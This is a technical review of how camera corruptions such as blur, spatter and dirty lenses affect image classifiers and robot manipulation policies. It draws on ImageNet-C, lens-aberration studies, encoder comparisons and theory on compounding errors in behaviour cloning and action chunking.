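The relative CE is 37.6 / 38.5, or about 98%. (The paper gives 97%, and the difference comes from rounding.) ResNet-50 makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet by CE, defocus harms the two networks almost equally by relative CE, and ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by retention. All three figures come from the same results, so two robot papers with the same measurements can reach different conclusions about which policy is more robust if they use different scores.

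Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a mean CE of 76.7% but a mean relative CE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that progress from AlexNet to ResNet brought higher accuracy but almost no change in robustness itself. Some larger networks did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101 had a mean CE of 62.2% and a mean relative CE of 80.1%, against 68.2% and 88.6% for the smaller ResNeXt-50. Shrinking CondenseNet, an already compact network, raised its mean CE from 80.8% to 84.6%, which is a concern for robots that run small networks to react quickly.

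### What the synthetic defocus and spatter leave out

ImageNet-C simulates defocus by convolving the whole photograph with a disc, a reasonable model of the blur circle from the thin-lens equation. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, point out that a real lens blurs each colour differently and that the shape of the blur changes from the centre of the picture to its edge. They also expect real blur over a whole picture to be weaker than synthetic blur at high severities.

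For a robot, the most important thing ImageNet-C's blur omits is probably distance. With a real lens, blur depends on how far away each object is. ImageNet-C blurs everything by the same amount because an ordinary photograph doesn't record distance. A robot with a badly focused camera may still see part of its workspace sharply, which the synthetic blur doesn't reproduce at any severity.

Spatter is the ImageNet-C corruption closest to a dirty lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as rain or mud that can occlude a lens. It is one of four extra corruptions, separate from the main 15, that researchers may use while developing a network.

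The software adds spatter to a finished photograph, so it can use only the information in that photograph. That excludes the light that a real droplet brings in from outside the frame. The haze from a greasy smudge depends on how bright a lamp really is, but an ordinary photograph records everything above a certain brightness as plain white. The photograph also doesn't determine the distance between the mud and the lens, which Park and colleagues found made a large difference to segmentation. A robot test that borrows this spatter therefore measures how a policy responds to blotches on a picture, and gives only a rougher idea of how it would respond to mud on its lens protector.

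### What training on corrupted images achieves

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, adding altered copies of the images to the training set. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested how far its benefits extend. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Their robustness score is the same as retention.

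A network trained without augmentation retained 61% of its accuracy under defocus, compared with 90% for one trained on motion blur and 98% for one trained on defocus itself. Similarly, training on speckle noise raised the share of accuracy retained under Gaussian noise from 81% to 97%. But Laugros and colleagues report that robustness to blur does not help with Gaussian noise.

They then trained networks on nine of their ten image alterations and tested each network on the one left out. Each did slightly better than the network trained without augmentation. For brightness changes, for example, retention rose from 94% to 97%. A varied training set therefore gives some protection against a corruption it does not contain, but less than training on the corruption itself.

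Müller and colleagues ran a more demanding test of resemblance, because every corruption was a blur of about the same strength. They used four kinds of lens aberration, the imperfections that stop a lens from focusing light to a point. Two of these are astigmatism, which smears a point in one direction, and coma, which gives it a lopsided tail. They trained networks on images from 100 ImageNet classes with these blurs, but not with the plain disc blur that ImageNet-C uses for defocus. The table gives the gain in accuracy at severity 3, in percentage points, with the four lens blurs averaged.

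| Network | Gain on the lens blurs in training | Gain on the disc blur left out |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 14.4 | 6.8 |
| MobileNet | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| ResNet101 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

The gain on the disc was between about half and four fifths of the gain on the blurs used in training. Augmentation carried over to a new blur, but changing the blur's shape removed a substantial part of the benefit.

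Resemblance to the training blur is still an imperfect predictor of improvement. At the same severity, DenseNet161 gained only 4.0 points on frosted-glass blur, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 10.2% to 25.0%. This conflicts with what Laugros and colleagues found about noise. The two teams used different networks and classes, and Müller and colleagues also blended each blurred image with its sharp original, so it is unclear why their results differ. On spatter, DenseNet161 gained 5.6 points, but EfficientNet-b0 lost between one and two points at the two highest severities, so training on blur seems to prepare networks poorly for blotches.

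Cleaning up images before classifying them can also increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich passed images through a standard noise-removal program, ResNet-50's mean CE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise, and that this outweighed the improvement on noisy ones.

### Real lenses can rank networks differently

A robotics team choosing between two networks by their accuracy on synthetic defocus needs to know whether the better one would also do better with a different blur. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) provides evidence by ranking 50 networks on accuracy under ImageNet-C's defocus and again under each of the four lens aberrations.

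They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.21, which means the two rankings put about 60% of pairs of networks in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. After they removed networks with special robustness training, the value rose to about 0.3 for three of the aberrations but was only 0.06 for coma.

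These low values may overstate the problem, because the 50 networks were the best performers and small differences in score can easily change the ranking of similar networks.

The same paper also tests a wider range of lens quality. Müller and colleagues selected 100 of 718 published lens designs, ranging from poor to excellent, and traced rays through each to calculate its blur. The 12 classifiers they tested averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean images, 67.8% with the blur of the real lens designs, and 48.3% with the single aberrations. The rankings from the last two tests agree on 53 of the 66 pairs of networks, a tau of about 0.6.

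The two rankings differ mostly near the top. A large vision transformer (a type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another) came first on the single aberrations but sixth on the real lens designs. The single aberrations were much stronger, so this network may do better relative to the others under heavy blur than under light blur. If so, a team would need to know how strong its robot's blur is before it could use the ranking.

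Average sharpness did predict the classifiers' average accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.86. Sharpness here means the finest detail that a lens reproduces with half its original contrast. Accuracy also fell by 10.2 points at the centre of the picture and by a further 7.4 towards the edge. A robot with a cheap lens could therefore have more trouble with a mug near the edge of its view than with one in the middle.

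Even this simulation leaves out flare, scattering and the effect of distance. It models the blur that comes from a lens's design, so it provides little evidence about the effects of dust, grease or scratches.

### Where current encoders stand

Many robot policies now use an image encoder that someone else has pretrained on a very large set of pictures. Some of these encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn by matching pictures with text, while others, such as the DINO series, learn from pictures alone.

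*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies of encoders and vision-language models. One tested 84 versions of CLIP and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur. Another applied 14 corruptions to vision-language models and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness, whereas the more accurate classifiers of 2019 also tended to have a lower CE. A team therefore can't assume that the most accurate model is the most robust.

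In a third study, the numbers that CLIP produces for different images become more alike as corruption gets more severe, which may be how corruption hurts performance. An action network that depends on those numbers would then have less information to tell scenes apart.

DINOv2 seems to resist blur well. In *Align & Invert* (2025), its features for 100 ImageNet pictures stayed close to those of the originals after Gaussian blur or a reduction in resolution, even when the pictures looked badly degraded. But the similarity score is an average over all the patches in a picture, so it could stay high even if the few patches that contain a mug's handle changed a great deal.

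Point matching, such as finding the same part of a chair in photographs of two different chairs, is closer to what a robot needs. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested this under adverse conditions and reported both an absolute score and a relative one, which reflects how much of its normal performance a model keeps. DINOv2's relative score was 92%, against 88% for features from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion had the higher absolute score, at 61% against 55%. Both models therefore lose little of their performance to the adverse conditions, but they still get a large share of the points wrong.

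An encoder that recognizes objects well may still locate them poorly. *DINOv3* (2025) compares how well encoders match points between different views of the same object, using clean images. DINOv3 found 64.4% of the matches and DINOv2 found 60.1%. SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, which both learn from images paired with text, found 49.4% and 39.9%. An encoder could therefore label a blurred mug correctly and still provide poor information about its position.

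### A label is easier to preserve than a grasp

A classifier should give the same output for a photograph of a mug if everything in it moves five pixels to the left. A policy should give a different output, because for the robot camera in the earlier example, five pixels correspond to about 9 mm at a distance of 30 cm, which is enough for a gripper to miss the handle. Training a model to ignore small shifts therefore improves a classifier but could remove information that a policy needs.

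One result from object detection seems to suggest the opposite. A detector has to locate objects as well as name them, and Müller and colleagues measured both kinds of error in eight detectors. They estimated how much the overall score would rise if all errors of one kind were corrected. By this measure, blur from lens aberrations harmed naming more than locating: the estimated gain from correcting labels rose from 2.7 to 5.3, while the gain from correcting locations fell from 6.4 to 5.6.

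The standard for a correct location was loose, however. A detector draws a box around each object, and the box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the overlap score from the segmentation tests) is at least 50%. A box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass, which for a mug 8 cm wide is an error of almost 3 cm. The result shows that detectors can still find the rough position of a blurred object, which might be enough to steer an arm towards a mug but not to close the gripper on its handle.

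Classification tests also treat every image as a separate problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions c, of

P( f(c(x)) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Here f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and D a fixed collection of labelled images. An error by f on one image does not change the next image. A policy has no fixed D, because each movement of the robot changes what the camera captures next. In this closed-loop operation, an early mistake can lead the robot to views that its training demonstrations never included.

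Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test, ImageNet-P, comes somewhat closer to this situation because each picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the change was in scale, ResNet-18 switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A policy with similar instability might reach for one place and then another. But the network's outputs don't affect the frames in ImageNet-P, so the test still has no feedback.

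Scoring each image separately also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Suppose a blotch causes a wrong prediction in 10% of images, and a policy makes 22 predictions per episode. If the blotch appears in a new random place in every image, about 90% of episodes will contain at least one wrong prediction. If it stays in one place throughout each episode, and that place alone determines whether it does harm, every prediction will be wrong in 10% of episodes and none will be wrong in the rest. Image-by-image accuracy is 90% in both cases. The robot would probably recover from many of the isolated errors, but it would fail in an episode where every prediction is wrong.

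### Fifteen encoders on ten robot tasks

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested whether familiar measures of an encoder's quality predict how well a robot will perform when conditions change. They compared ten pretrained vision transformers and five pretrained ResNets. Four of these 15 encoders (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) came from projects aimed at robot manipulation or control and had learned largely from videos of people handling objects.

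The ten tasks came from two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, the arm opened a microwave, slid one cabinet open, pulled another open, turned a knob and switched on a light. In Meta-World, the arm fitted a ring onto a peg, moved an object between bins, pushed a button, opened a drawer and hammered a nail.

For each task, Burns and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network on top of it by behaviour cloning, using ten demonstrations. They repeated this with two camera angles and three random starting points, which gave 60 policies per encoder and 900 in all. They then tested each policy, without further training, in ten altered versions of its simulator. These versions had different lighting, different textures on objects and surfaces, or one, three or nine added distracting objects.

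The four encoders built for robots did well under the original conditions, especially R3M and VIP. Under altered conditions, the best of the four ranked only seventh. The success rate of one version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%, or 17% of its original value. Six of the seven best encoders under altered conditions were vision transformers.

Burns and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would have predicted these results. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor for vision transformers. Shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline instead of its surface texture, was also a poor predictor for them, although it has predicted robustness in image classification. Success under the original conditions was a better predictor, with some large exceptions such as MVP.

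The best predictor for vision transformers was what the paper calls emergent segmentation. A vision transformer gives each patch of an image a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the network's summary of the image. In some encoders, the heavily weighted patches trace the outline of the main object, although the encoders weren't trained to do this. Burns and colleagues used intersection over union to measure how closely these patches matched hand-drawn outlines. Encoders with higher scores tended to produce policies that coped better with the altered simulators. Even with nine distracting objects in the scene, the encoders with the best segmentation had the highest success rates.

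A plausible explanation is that such an encoder responds mainly to objects, so its output changes little when the wall behind them changes colour. But two features of the study make this explanation less certain.

The predictors did not face the same test. Burns and colleagues could calculate ImageNet accuracy and shape bias for only seven of the ten vision transformers, and the three missing ones included both versions of MVP. The segmentation result uses all ten. If the MVP encoders had both poor segmentation and poor robustness, they would strengthen that correlation without having any effect on the others. (A strong correlation with shape bias among the ResNets rests on just three networks.)

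The encoders also differed in their training. DINO and MoCo-v3, two of the stronger methods, train on images augmented with random blur and colour changes, whereas the MVP encoders trained without augmentation. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation matters more than whether an encoder learns from labels. Augmentation might produce both good segmentation and robust policies. If so, choosing encoders for segmentation alone would improve robustness less than the correlation suggests.

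They also ran one test on a real robot, the two-armed ALOHA, with four cameras. The robot learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a screwdriver, then had to do so with the screwdriver in new positions and light from a new direction. A policy that started from MoCo-v3, which has good segmentation, succeeded in four of ten attempts, and one that started from MVP failed all ten. With ten attempts each, two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Comparing two encoders also can't establish a correlation.

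The failures are more informative. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver. The MoCo-v3 policy, which had the better encoder, located it reliably but often missed the right point to grasp.

Later work on the DINO series fits the segmentation explanation. Burns and colleagues were surprised that DINOv2 did worse than its predecessor in their simulators, although it came from a larger model and far more data. *DINOv3* reports a similar reversal in object discovery, the task of finding the outlines of objects without using labels. The original DINO was very good at this task, DINOv2 was not, and DINOv3 outperformed both. If segmentation drives robustness, DINOv3 should also do well in the robot tasks Burns and colleagues used.

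None of this work tested a dirty lens. Changes in lighting, texture and distracting objects alter the scene, but the camera still takes a sharp picture of it, so the image contains the information the policy needs and a good encoder can pick it out. Mud on the lens removes some of that information, and condensation blurs the edges that segmentation relies on. An encoder that traces a mug perfectly in a clear picture might trace the mud instead. Researchers could check this without a robot or further training by repeating the segmentation measurement on photographs taken through contaminated glass, such as those of Park and colleagues.

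### Method, models and corruptions

The method of ImageNet-C carries over well to robots. Comparing corrupted images with clean ones, increasing the severity in steps and keeping the test corruptions out of training all make as much sense for a policy as for a classifier. The two necessary changes are to count completed episodes instead of correct labels and to keep a simulated stain in place for the whole episode.

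Robot tests also have much less statistical power. ImageNet-C uses 50,000 photographs at each setting, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With 200 robot episodes per setting, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and running all 75 ImageNet-C settings would take 15,000 episodes for each policy. Small differences between policies in such studies are often due to chance.

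The ranking of models carries over much less reliably. Even among classifiers, changing the shape of the blur reordered the best networks. In the robot simulators, the vision transformers with the highest ImageNet accuracy were not reliably the most robust. In *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence*, DINOv2 beat the first DINO at matching points under adverse conditions, by 55% to 35%, but it did worse in Burns and colleagues' robot tasks. The two studies used different disturbances and possibly different model sizes, so this reversal has more than one possible cause. Still, a team that chose between the two encoders using the matching results would have picked the worse one for those robot tasks.

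An encoder is also only one part of a policy. Two policies with the same encoder may differ in their cameras, their training demonstrations and how they use the arm's joint angles. Classification results can help a team shortlist encoders, but the team needs robot tests to make the final choice.

The ranking of corruptions seems to be the finding least likely to carry over to robots. When Laugros and colleagues covered parts of their images with square masks 5% to 15% of the image's size, their ordinary network retained 95% of its accuracy, compared with 78% when they blurred the whole image. A dog with a square over one leg is still easy to recognise, but a robot may need the very part that the square covers. A stain that hides the point where the fingers meet the handle might harm the robot's performance more than a moderate blur over the whole image.

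These rankings also depend on the strength chosen for each corruption. Laugros and colleagues set the minimum strength at the point where their network's accuracy began to fall and the maximum at the point where the picture became disturbing to look at. A robot's grasp could start to fail well below that range. In their experiments, the same network retained 61% of its accuracy under defocus in one case and 78% in another, probably because the blur was stronger in the first.

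ImageNet-C has the same limitation. AlexNet mislabels an average of 71.8% of images with spatter and 82.0% of images with defocus, but severity 3 spatter has no physical relation to severity 3 defocus. To make a comparison useful to a robot's owner, researchers would need to start from physical conditions, such as a measured amount of mud and a known focusing error, and count how many episodes fail under each.

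## Why a small visual error can grow during an episode

After a robot acts on a misleading image, its later movements can average out the mistake, leave it in place or make it larger. A model with one moving part can produce all three outcomes. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real arm.

### A gripper that corrects a tenth of its error

A gripper slides left and right above a mug's handle. Let xₜ be its distance to the right of the handle at step t, in millimetres, with negative values for positions to the left. The policy estimates this distance from the camera image, with an error eₜ, and moves the gripper left by a tenth of the estimate:

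xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1 · (xₜ + eₜ) = 0.9 · xₜ − 0.1 · eₜ

With a clean lens, eₜ is zero and the distance shrinks by 10% per step. A gripper that starts 50 mm away is about a quarter of a millimetre away after 50 steps.

If a stain makes every estimate 5 mm too high, the gripper comes to rest 5 mm to the left of the handle, where the estimate is zero. The equation confirms this, because when x stops changing, x = 0.9x − 0.5, so x = −5. The feedback still works, but it steers the gripper to the wrong place. A faster correction gets the gripper there sooner without reducing the final error.

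Flickering noise behaves differently. Let each eₜ be an independent random number with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 5 mm. Since eₜ is independent of xₜ, their variances add, and the variance V of the gripper's position follows

Vₜ₊₁ = 0.81 · Vₜ + 0.01 · σ²

The variance V of the gripper's position error settles where V = 0.81V + 0.01σ², so V = σ²/19. With σ = 5 mm, the standard deviation is 5/√19, or about 1.15 mm. One bad frame moves the gripper by only a tenth of that frame's error, and later frames are as likely to move it back as to move it further.

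The typical error per image is 5 mm in both cases. Suppose a grasp works only within 3 mm of the handle, and the stain's bias varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If both errors follow a bell curve, the gripper is out of range about 1% of the time with flickering noise and in about 55% of episodes with a stain.

Slowly changing errors fall in between. If each frame's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous frame's, as might happen when a droplet slides slowly down the glass, the standard deviation of the gripper's position is about 3.5 mm.

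### When the estimate gets worse off the demonstrated path

The stain in this example shifts the estimate by the same amount everywhere. A learned policy is usually most accurate near the positions in its demonstrations, so its error may depend on where the gripper is. Let the error be e = −(b + S · x), where b is the bias at the demonstrated position and S is the extra error for each millimetre away from it. The equation becomes

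xₜ₊₁ = (0.9 + 0.1 · S) · xₜ + 0.1 · b

If S is below 1, the gripper settles at b / (1 − S). A 1 mm bias then leaves it 2 mm off when S is 0.5, and 10 mm off when S is 0.9. If S is 1.5, the existing error is multiplied by 1.05 at every step and the bias keeps adding to it. Starting exactly over the handle, the gripper is 0.1 · (1.05⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.05, or about 21 mm, off after 50 steps. (A single 1 mm displacement with no continuing bias would grow to 11.5 mm.)

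An S above 1 is hard to reach. With S at 1.5, when the gripper is 10 mm to the right of the handle, the policy estimates that it is 6 mm to the left and moves it further right. A stain could cause this if the gripper drifted, the stain then hid the handle, and the policy aimed at another edge of the mug instead. If a stain only makes the policy underestimate its error, S is below 1 and the error stays limited.

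Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved a general version of this result for robots with known linear dynamics. They describe the robot by its sensitivity Φ, the largest displacement that estimation errors of at most 1 mm can cause. Let R₀ be the largest estimation error at the training positions, and let S limit how fast the error grows within a radius r of them. If the planned path stays on training positions and Φ is at most 1 / (S + R₀/r), the estimation error never exceeds

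R₀ / (1 − S · Φ)

In the gripper model, a constant 1 mm error can displace the gripper by 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 mm, so Φ is 1. With R₀ equal to b, the bound is b / (1 − S), which is exactly where the gripper settles.

This bound accounts for sensing error directly, so it can cover a dirty lens. If the stain and the scene do not change, the same position always gives the same image, as the theorem requires. An engineer would have to measure R₀ and S with the stain on the lens, because the values for a clean lens could be much too low. A VLA is harder to analyse because it has no explicit position estimate and its response is not linear.

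Dean and colleagues tested the theory with clean synthetic images and a driving simulator. They estimated position in three ways, including with a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images. With all three methods, the error increased with distance from the nearest training position. Standard controllers drove the system away from the training data until both perception and control failed, while controllers designed using the theory's error bound kept the system close to the training data.

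A low average error in the position estimate does not guarantee that a robot will stay on course. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) describes a system whose position estimate is correct everywhere in its working range except at a single point, so its average error over the range is zero. A planned path through that point can still push the system out of the range permanently. Unlike an arm that holds its position, this system drifts away if left alone, but the same concern applies to small stains on a camera. A stain may affect the estimate at only a few arm positions, and one of them may be where the gripper closes.

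### What theorems about imitation cover

Most theory about growing errors in behaviour cloning concerns a different source of error, in which the robot's observations are accurate but the policy has copied the demonstrator imperfectly. The best-known result is a 2010 bound by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Suppose that in situations the demonstrator visits, the policy chooses a different action with probability at most ε, and that each step of an episode can cost at most 1. If the first mistake comes at step t of an H-step episode, it can spoil at most the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all t gives an expected extra cost of at most

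ε · H · (H + 1) / 2

The average number of spoiled predictions therefore grows at most with the square of the episode's length. With H = 22 predictions per episode and a chance ε = 1% of a mistake at each, the average is at most 2.5, compared with 0.22 if mistakes had no after-effects. The limit is lower for the success rate, because an episode can fail only once. The policy's success rate can be at most Hε, or 22 percentage points, below the demonstrator's.

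The bound makes no assumption about recovery, so it covers the case where one mistake ruins the rest of the episode. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that ε is meaningful for discrete choices such as chess moves, but a policy that outputs continuous movements almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. A movement of 10.1 mm instead of 10 mm counts as a mistake, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. VLAs that output discrete tokens can match exactly, but rounding movements to tokens introduces a small error.

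Simchowitz and colleagues then show that continuous actions can be much worse. They construct problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. For any learning method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, the execution error on at least one of these problems grows in proportion to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, even though the error on the demonstrations can be small. The factor of 1.05 matches the one in the gripper model by coincidence. It comes from their proof and is not a measured growth rate for robots.

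They illustrate the difficulty with a system in one dimension:

xₜ₊₁ = ±ρ · xₜ + uₜ, with ρ greater than 1

Here uₜ is the policy's action, and the policy should keep x at zero without knowing whether the sign is plus or minus. It cannot learn the sign from demonstrations that never leave zero. If the policy responds with u = k · x, each step multiplies the error by ρ + k in one case and k − ρ in the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has a size of ρ or more, so the error grows in that case. The full proof uses more dimensions, which allows each system to be stable when no action is applied.

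Several conditions avoid the exponential growth:

- The demonstrations are varied enough to cover the situations around the usual path, and the demonstrator corrects disturbances.
- The learned policy and the robot are stable together, meaning that the effect of a disturbance decays. The execution error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode.
- The policy uses action chunks, memory or randomness that depends on the situation. Such policies can escape this particular construction, though Simchowitz and colleagues do not prove that they always help.

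If the robot itself is unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Applying these results to a dirty camera requires extra assumptions. If the stain is persistent and the same situation always produces the same image, one can treat the stain and the network as a single, less accurate policy. The upper bounds then hold for that policy, provided that its error is measured on corrupted images of the demonstrator's situations. The usual validation error does not meet this condition because it is measured on clean images.

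The exponential lower bound does not transfer in the same way, because it proves that hard problems exist for any learner of a certain type, not that a particular stain on a particular robot creates one. Collecting more demonstrations may not help. If a stain hides the mug completely, two mug positions can produce the same image, and a policy that uses only that image cannot choose the right action for both.

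### How action chunks change the feedback

While a robot executes an action chunk, new visual errors cannot affect it. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. The learned policy must also be stable under the robot dynamics implied by its own plan, though these need not match the real dynamics. If the chunks are long enough, the error in execution is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the episode's length.

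The theorem's guarantee depends on how many actions the robot executes before predicting again. It does not cover a policy that predicts ten actions but executes only the first. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds the gripper at whatever position the policy commands. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, does not meet it, and chunks made its performance much worse.

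Suppose the policy in the gripper model plans a chunk of ten movements from one estimate of the distance, each covering a tenth of the distance that should remain. A visual error in that estimate affects all ten movements, which together cover 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the estimated distance.

| Visual error | Gripper error, new image every step | Gripper error, new image every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
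| Fixed bias of 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| Flickering noise, standard deviation 5 mm | 1.15 mm | 3.5 mm |
| Bias of 1 mm with S = 1.5, after 50 steps | 21 mm | 6 mm |

Executing actions in chunks does not reduce a fixed bias. It makes noise that varies from image to image three times as harmful, because the robot averages over fewer images. Chunking helps most when feedback makes the error grow, because the policy has fewer chances to react to its own misperception.

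Chunks also delay useful corrections. If someone bumps the mug just after the camera takes an image, the arm keeps reaching for the old position until the chunk ends. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) illustrates how a delay can reduce success. In simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks with deliberate disturbances, a special recovery procedure achieved 73.3% success when it started at the right moment, 65.8% when it started 10 steps late, and 58.3% when it started 40 steps late. These figures do not measure the effect of chunk length itself.

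An old plan can be better than a new one if the camera has just become dirty. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* compared the two for SmolVLA, which predicted 50 actions at a time and executed eight. When corruption began, the remaining 42 actions still came from a clean image. Their median distance from what the policy would have predicted with a clean image at that moment was 0.643, compared with 1.294 for a new plan based on the corrupted image. This advantage disappears if the lens was dirty from the start, because then no plan comes from a clean image.

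### How robots absorb errors

A visual error does not always grow, and contact can remove some of it. If a gripper's jaws open to 40 mm and the handle is 12 mm wide, the handle fits between them with up to 14 mm of error either way. As the jaws close, they push the handle toward the middle. The 5 mm bias from the gripper model would then do no harm along the direction in which the jaws close, though it could still affect how far they reach around the handle.

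Once the robot has a firm grip, it needs less visual information to keep hold of the object. *Blackout vs. Freeze* tested simulated camera faults that began either at the start of an episode or after the gripper had closed. With a black wrist image, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the fault began at the start and 77.3% when it began after the gripper had closed. With a frozen wrist image, the figures were 0% and 69.3%. A later fault also affects fewer steps, so the grip may explain only part of the difference. A grip did not help when the policy could not track the rest of the scene. With a frozen scene camera, success was only 6.7% even when the fault began after the gripper had closed.

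Dirt on a camera does not affect joint-angle readings, so a policy can still use them as feedback. When the wrist image went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes if it received the arm's joint state, while a version trained without that input dropped it in 28.7%. The joint state shows where the arm is but not where the object is, so the policy can use it to correct only some errors.

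A clean camera can help the robot correct errors that arise elsewhere. In *ActFovea* (2026), a VLA's success rate fell from 93.0% to 83.1% when its actions drifted, and to 49.3% with a persistent overlay on its images. The two disturbances have no common scale of strength, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the gripper model, in which the policy can use accurate images to correct a displaced gripper, but a persistent visual error distorts the correction itself.

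The success of retries depends even more on whether the error changes between attempts. If each grasp attempt has a 30% chance of missing and the misses are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail 2.7% of the time. But if a stain causes the miss and the robot approaches from the same place each time, the second and third attempts will probably miss too. A retry is more useful if the robot first backs off and approaches from another angle, which moves the handle to a different part of the image.

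### Testing whether errors really compound

A low success rate on corrupted images does not prove that errors compound, because the corruption could also cause a bad action at a critical moment. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how wrong the robot's actions are before they affect what the camera sees next.

They could measure this by recording a clean episode and making a corrupted copy of each image. At every recorded state, the policy would predict actions from both versions, using the same random numbers, and the robot would execute neither. The difference is the single-image action error. The researchers would then run new episodes from the same starting positions:

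- with clean images throughout;
- with corrupted images throughout;
- with corrupted images for a short period, followed by clean ones;
- with clean images throughout, but with the recorded action errors added to the robot's commands.

In the last run, the action errors are as large as in the corrupted run, but the policy receives clean images of their effects. If the robot fails much more often with corrupted images than in this run, the extra failures come from corrupted feedback. In the run with a short period of corruption, the robot should move closer to the path it takes with clean images once the corruption ends if it corrects its errors, and farther from that path if the errors compound.

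Comparing action error with success matters because a policy can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments, a policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in execution rose.

An experiment could combine measurements from two studies to show whether the robot was drifting before it failed or failed suddenly. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) defines recovery time as the time from a disturbance, such as a 5 mm shift of the gripper, until the policy's predicted action is again close to the normal path for that phase of the task. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) logs the first wrong grasp, drop or stall in each failed episode, although software assigns these labels and nobody checked them by hand.

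An error can grow when a camera freezes. In the gripper model, suppose the image freezes when the gripper is 50 mm to the right of the handle. The policy keeps commanding the gripper to move 5 mm left at each step, so it reaches the handle after ten steps and is 200 mm past it after 50. *Blackout vs. Freeze* found a similar pattern in simulated arms with a frozen wrist image. For the first 20 steps, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was close to zero, which means the directions were unrelated. A stain is less extreme because the rest of the image continues to update.

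*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* comes closest to the full experiment. In its main LIBERO tests, four kinds of blur and simulated fog affected both of SmolVLA's cameras. The policy completed 71.5% of clean episodes. Success fell to 43.9% when the corruption began partway through and stayed, and to 57.2% when it cleared after eight predictions, or up to 64 movements. The return of clean images therefore prevented about half of the additional failures seen with persistent corruption, but the rest still occurred after the view had cleared.

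The researchers also varied when the corruption began, so we can roughly check for compounding. Suppose corruption adds the same risk of a fatal error at every moment, regardless of earlier errors. If a fraction R of the episodes that succeed without corruption still succeed when the whole episode is corrupted, then a fraction R^q should still succeed when only the last fraction q is corrupted. With zoom blur, for example, success falls from 71.5% to 11.0% when the whole episode is corrupted, so R is 0.15. Corrupting only the second half should leave √0.15, or 39%, of the successes. The table applies this calculation to each corruption and averages the results.

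| Corruption begins | Success expected from constant risk | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32.5% (used to set the risk) | 32.5% |
| 10% of the way through | 34% | 33.5% |
| 25% | 37% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 44% | 45.1% |
| 75% | 55% | 53.9% |

The constant-risk model fits within three percentage points everywhere. Longer corruption causes more failures, but these results show no sign that the risk builds up over the whole episode. Errors could still compound over shorter periods. For example, a gripper could drift for 30 steps and then miss the handle. If this were equally likely at any point in the episode, the risk would look constant.

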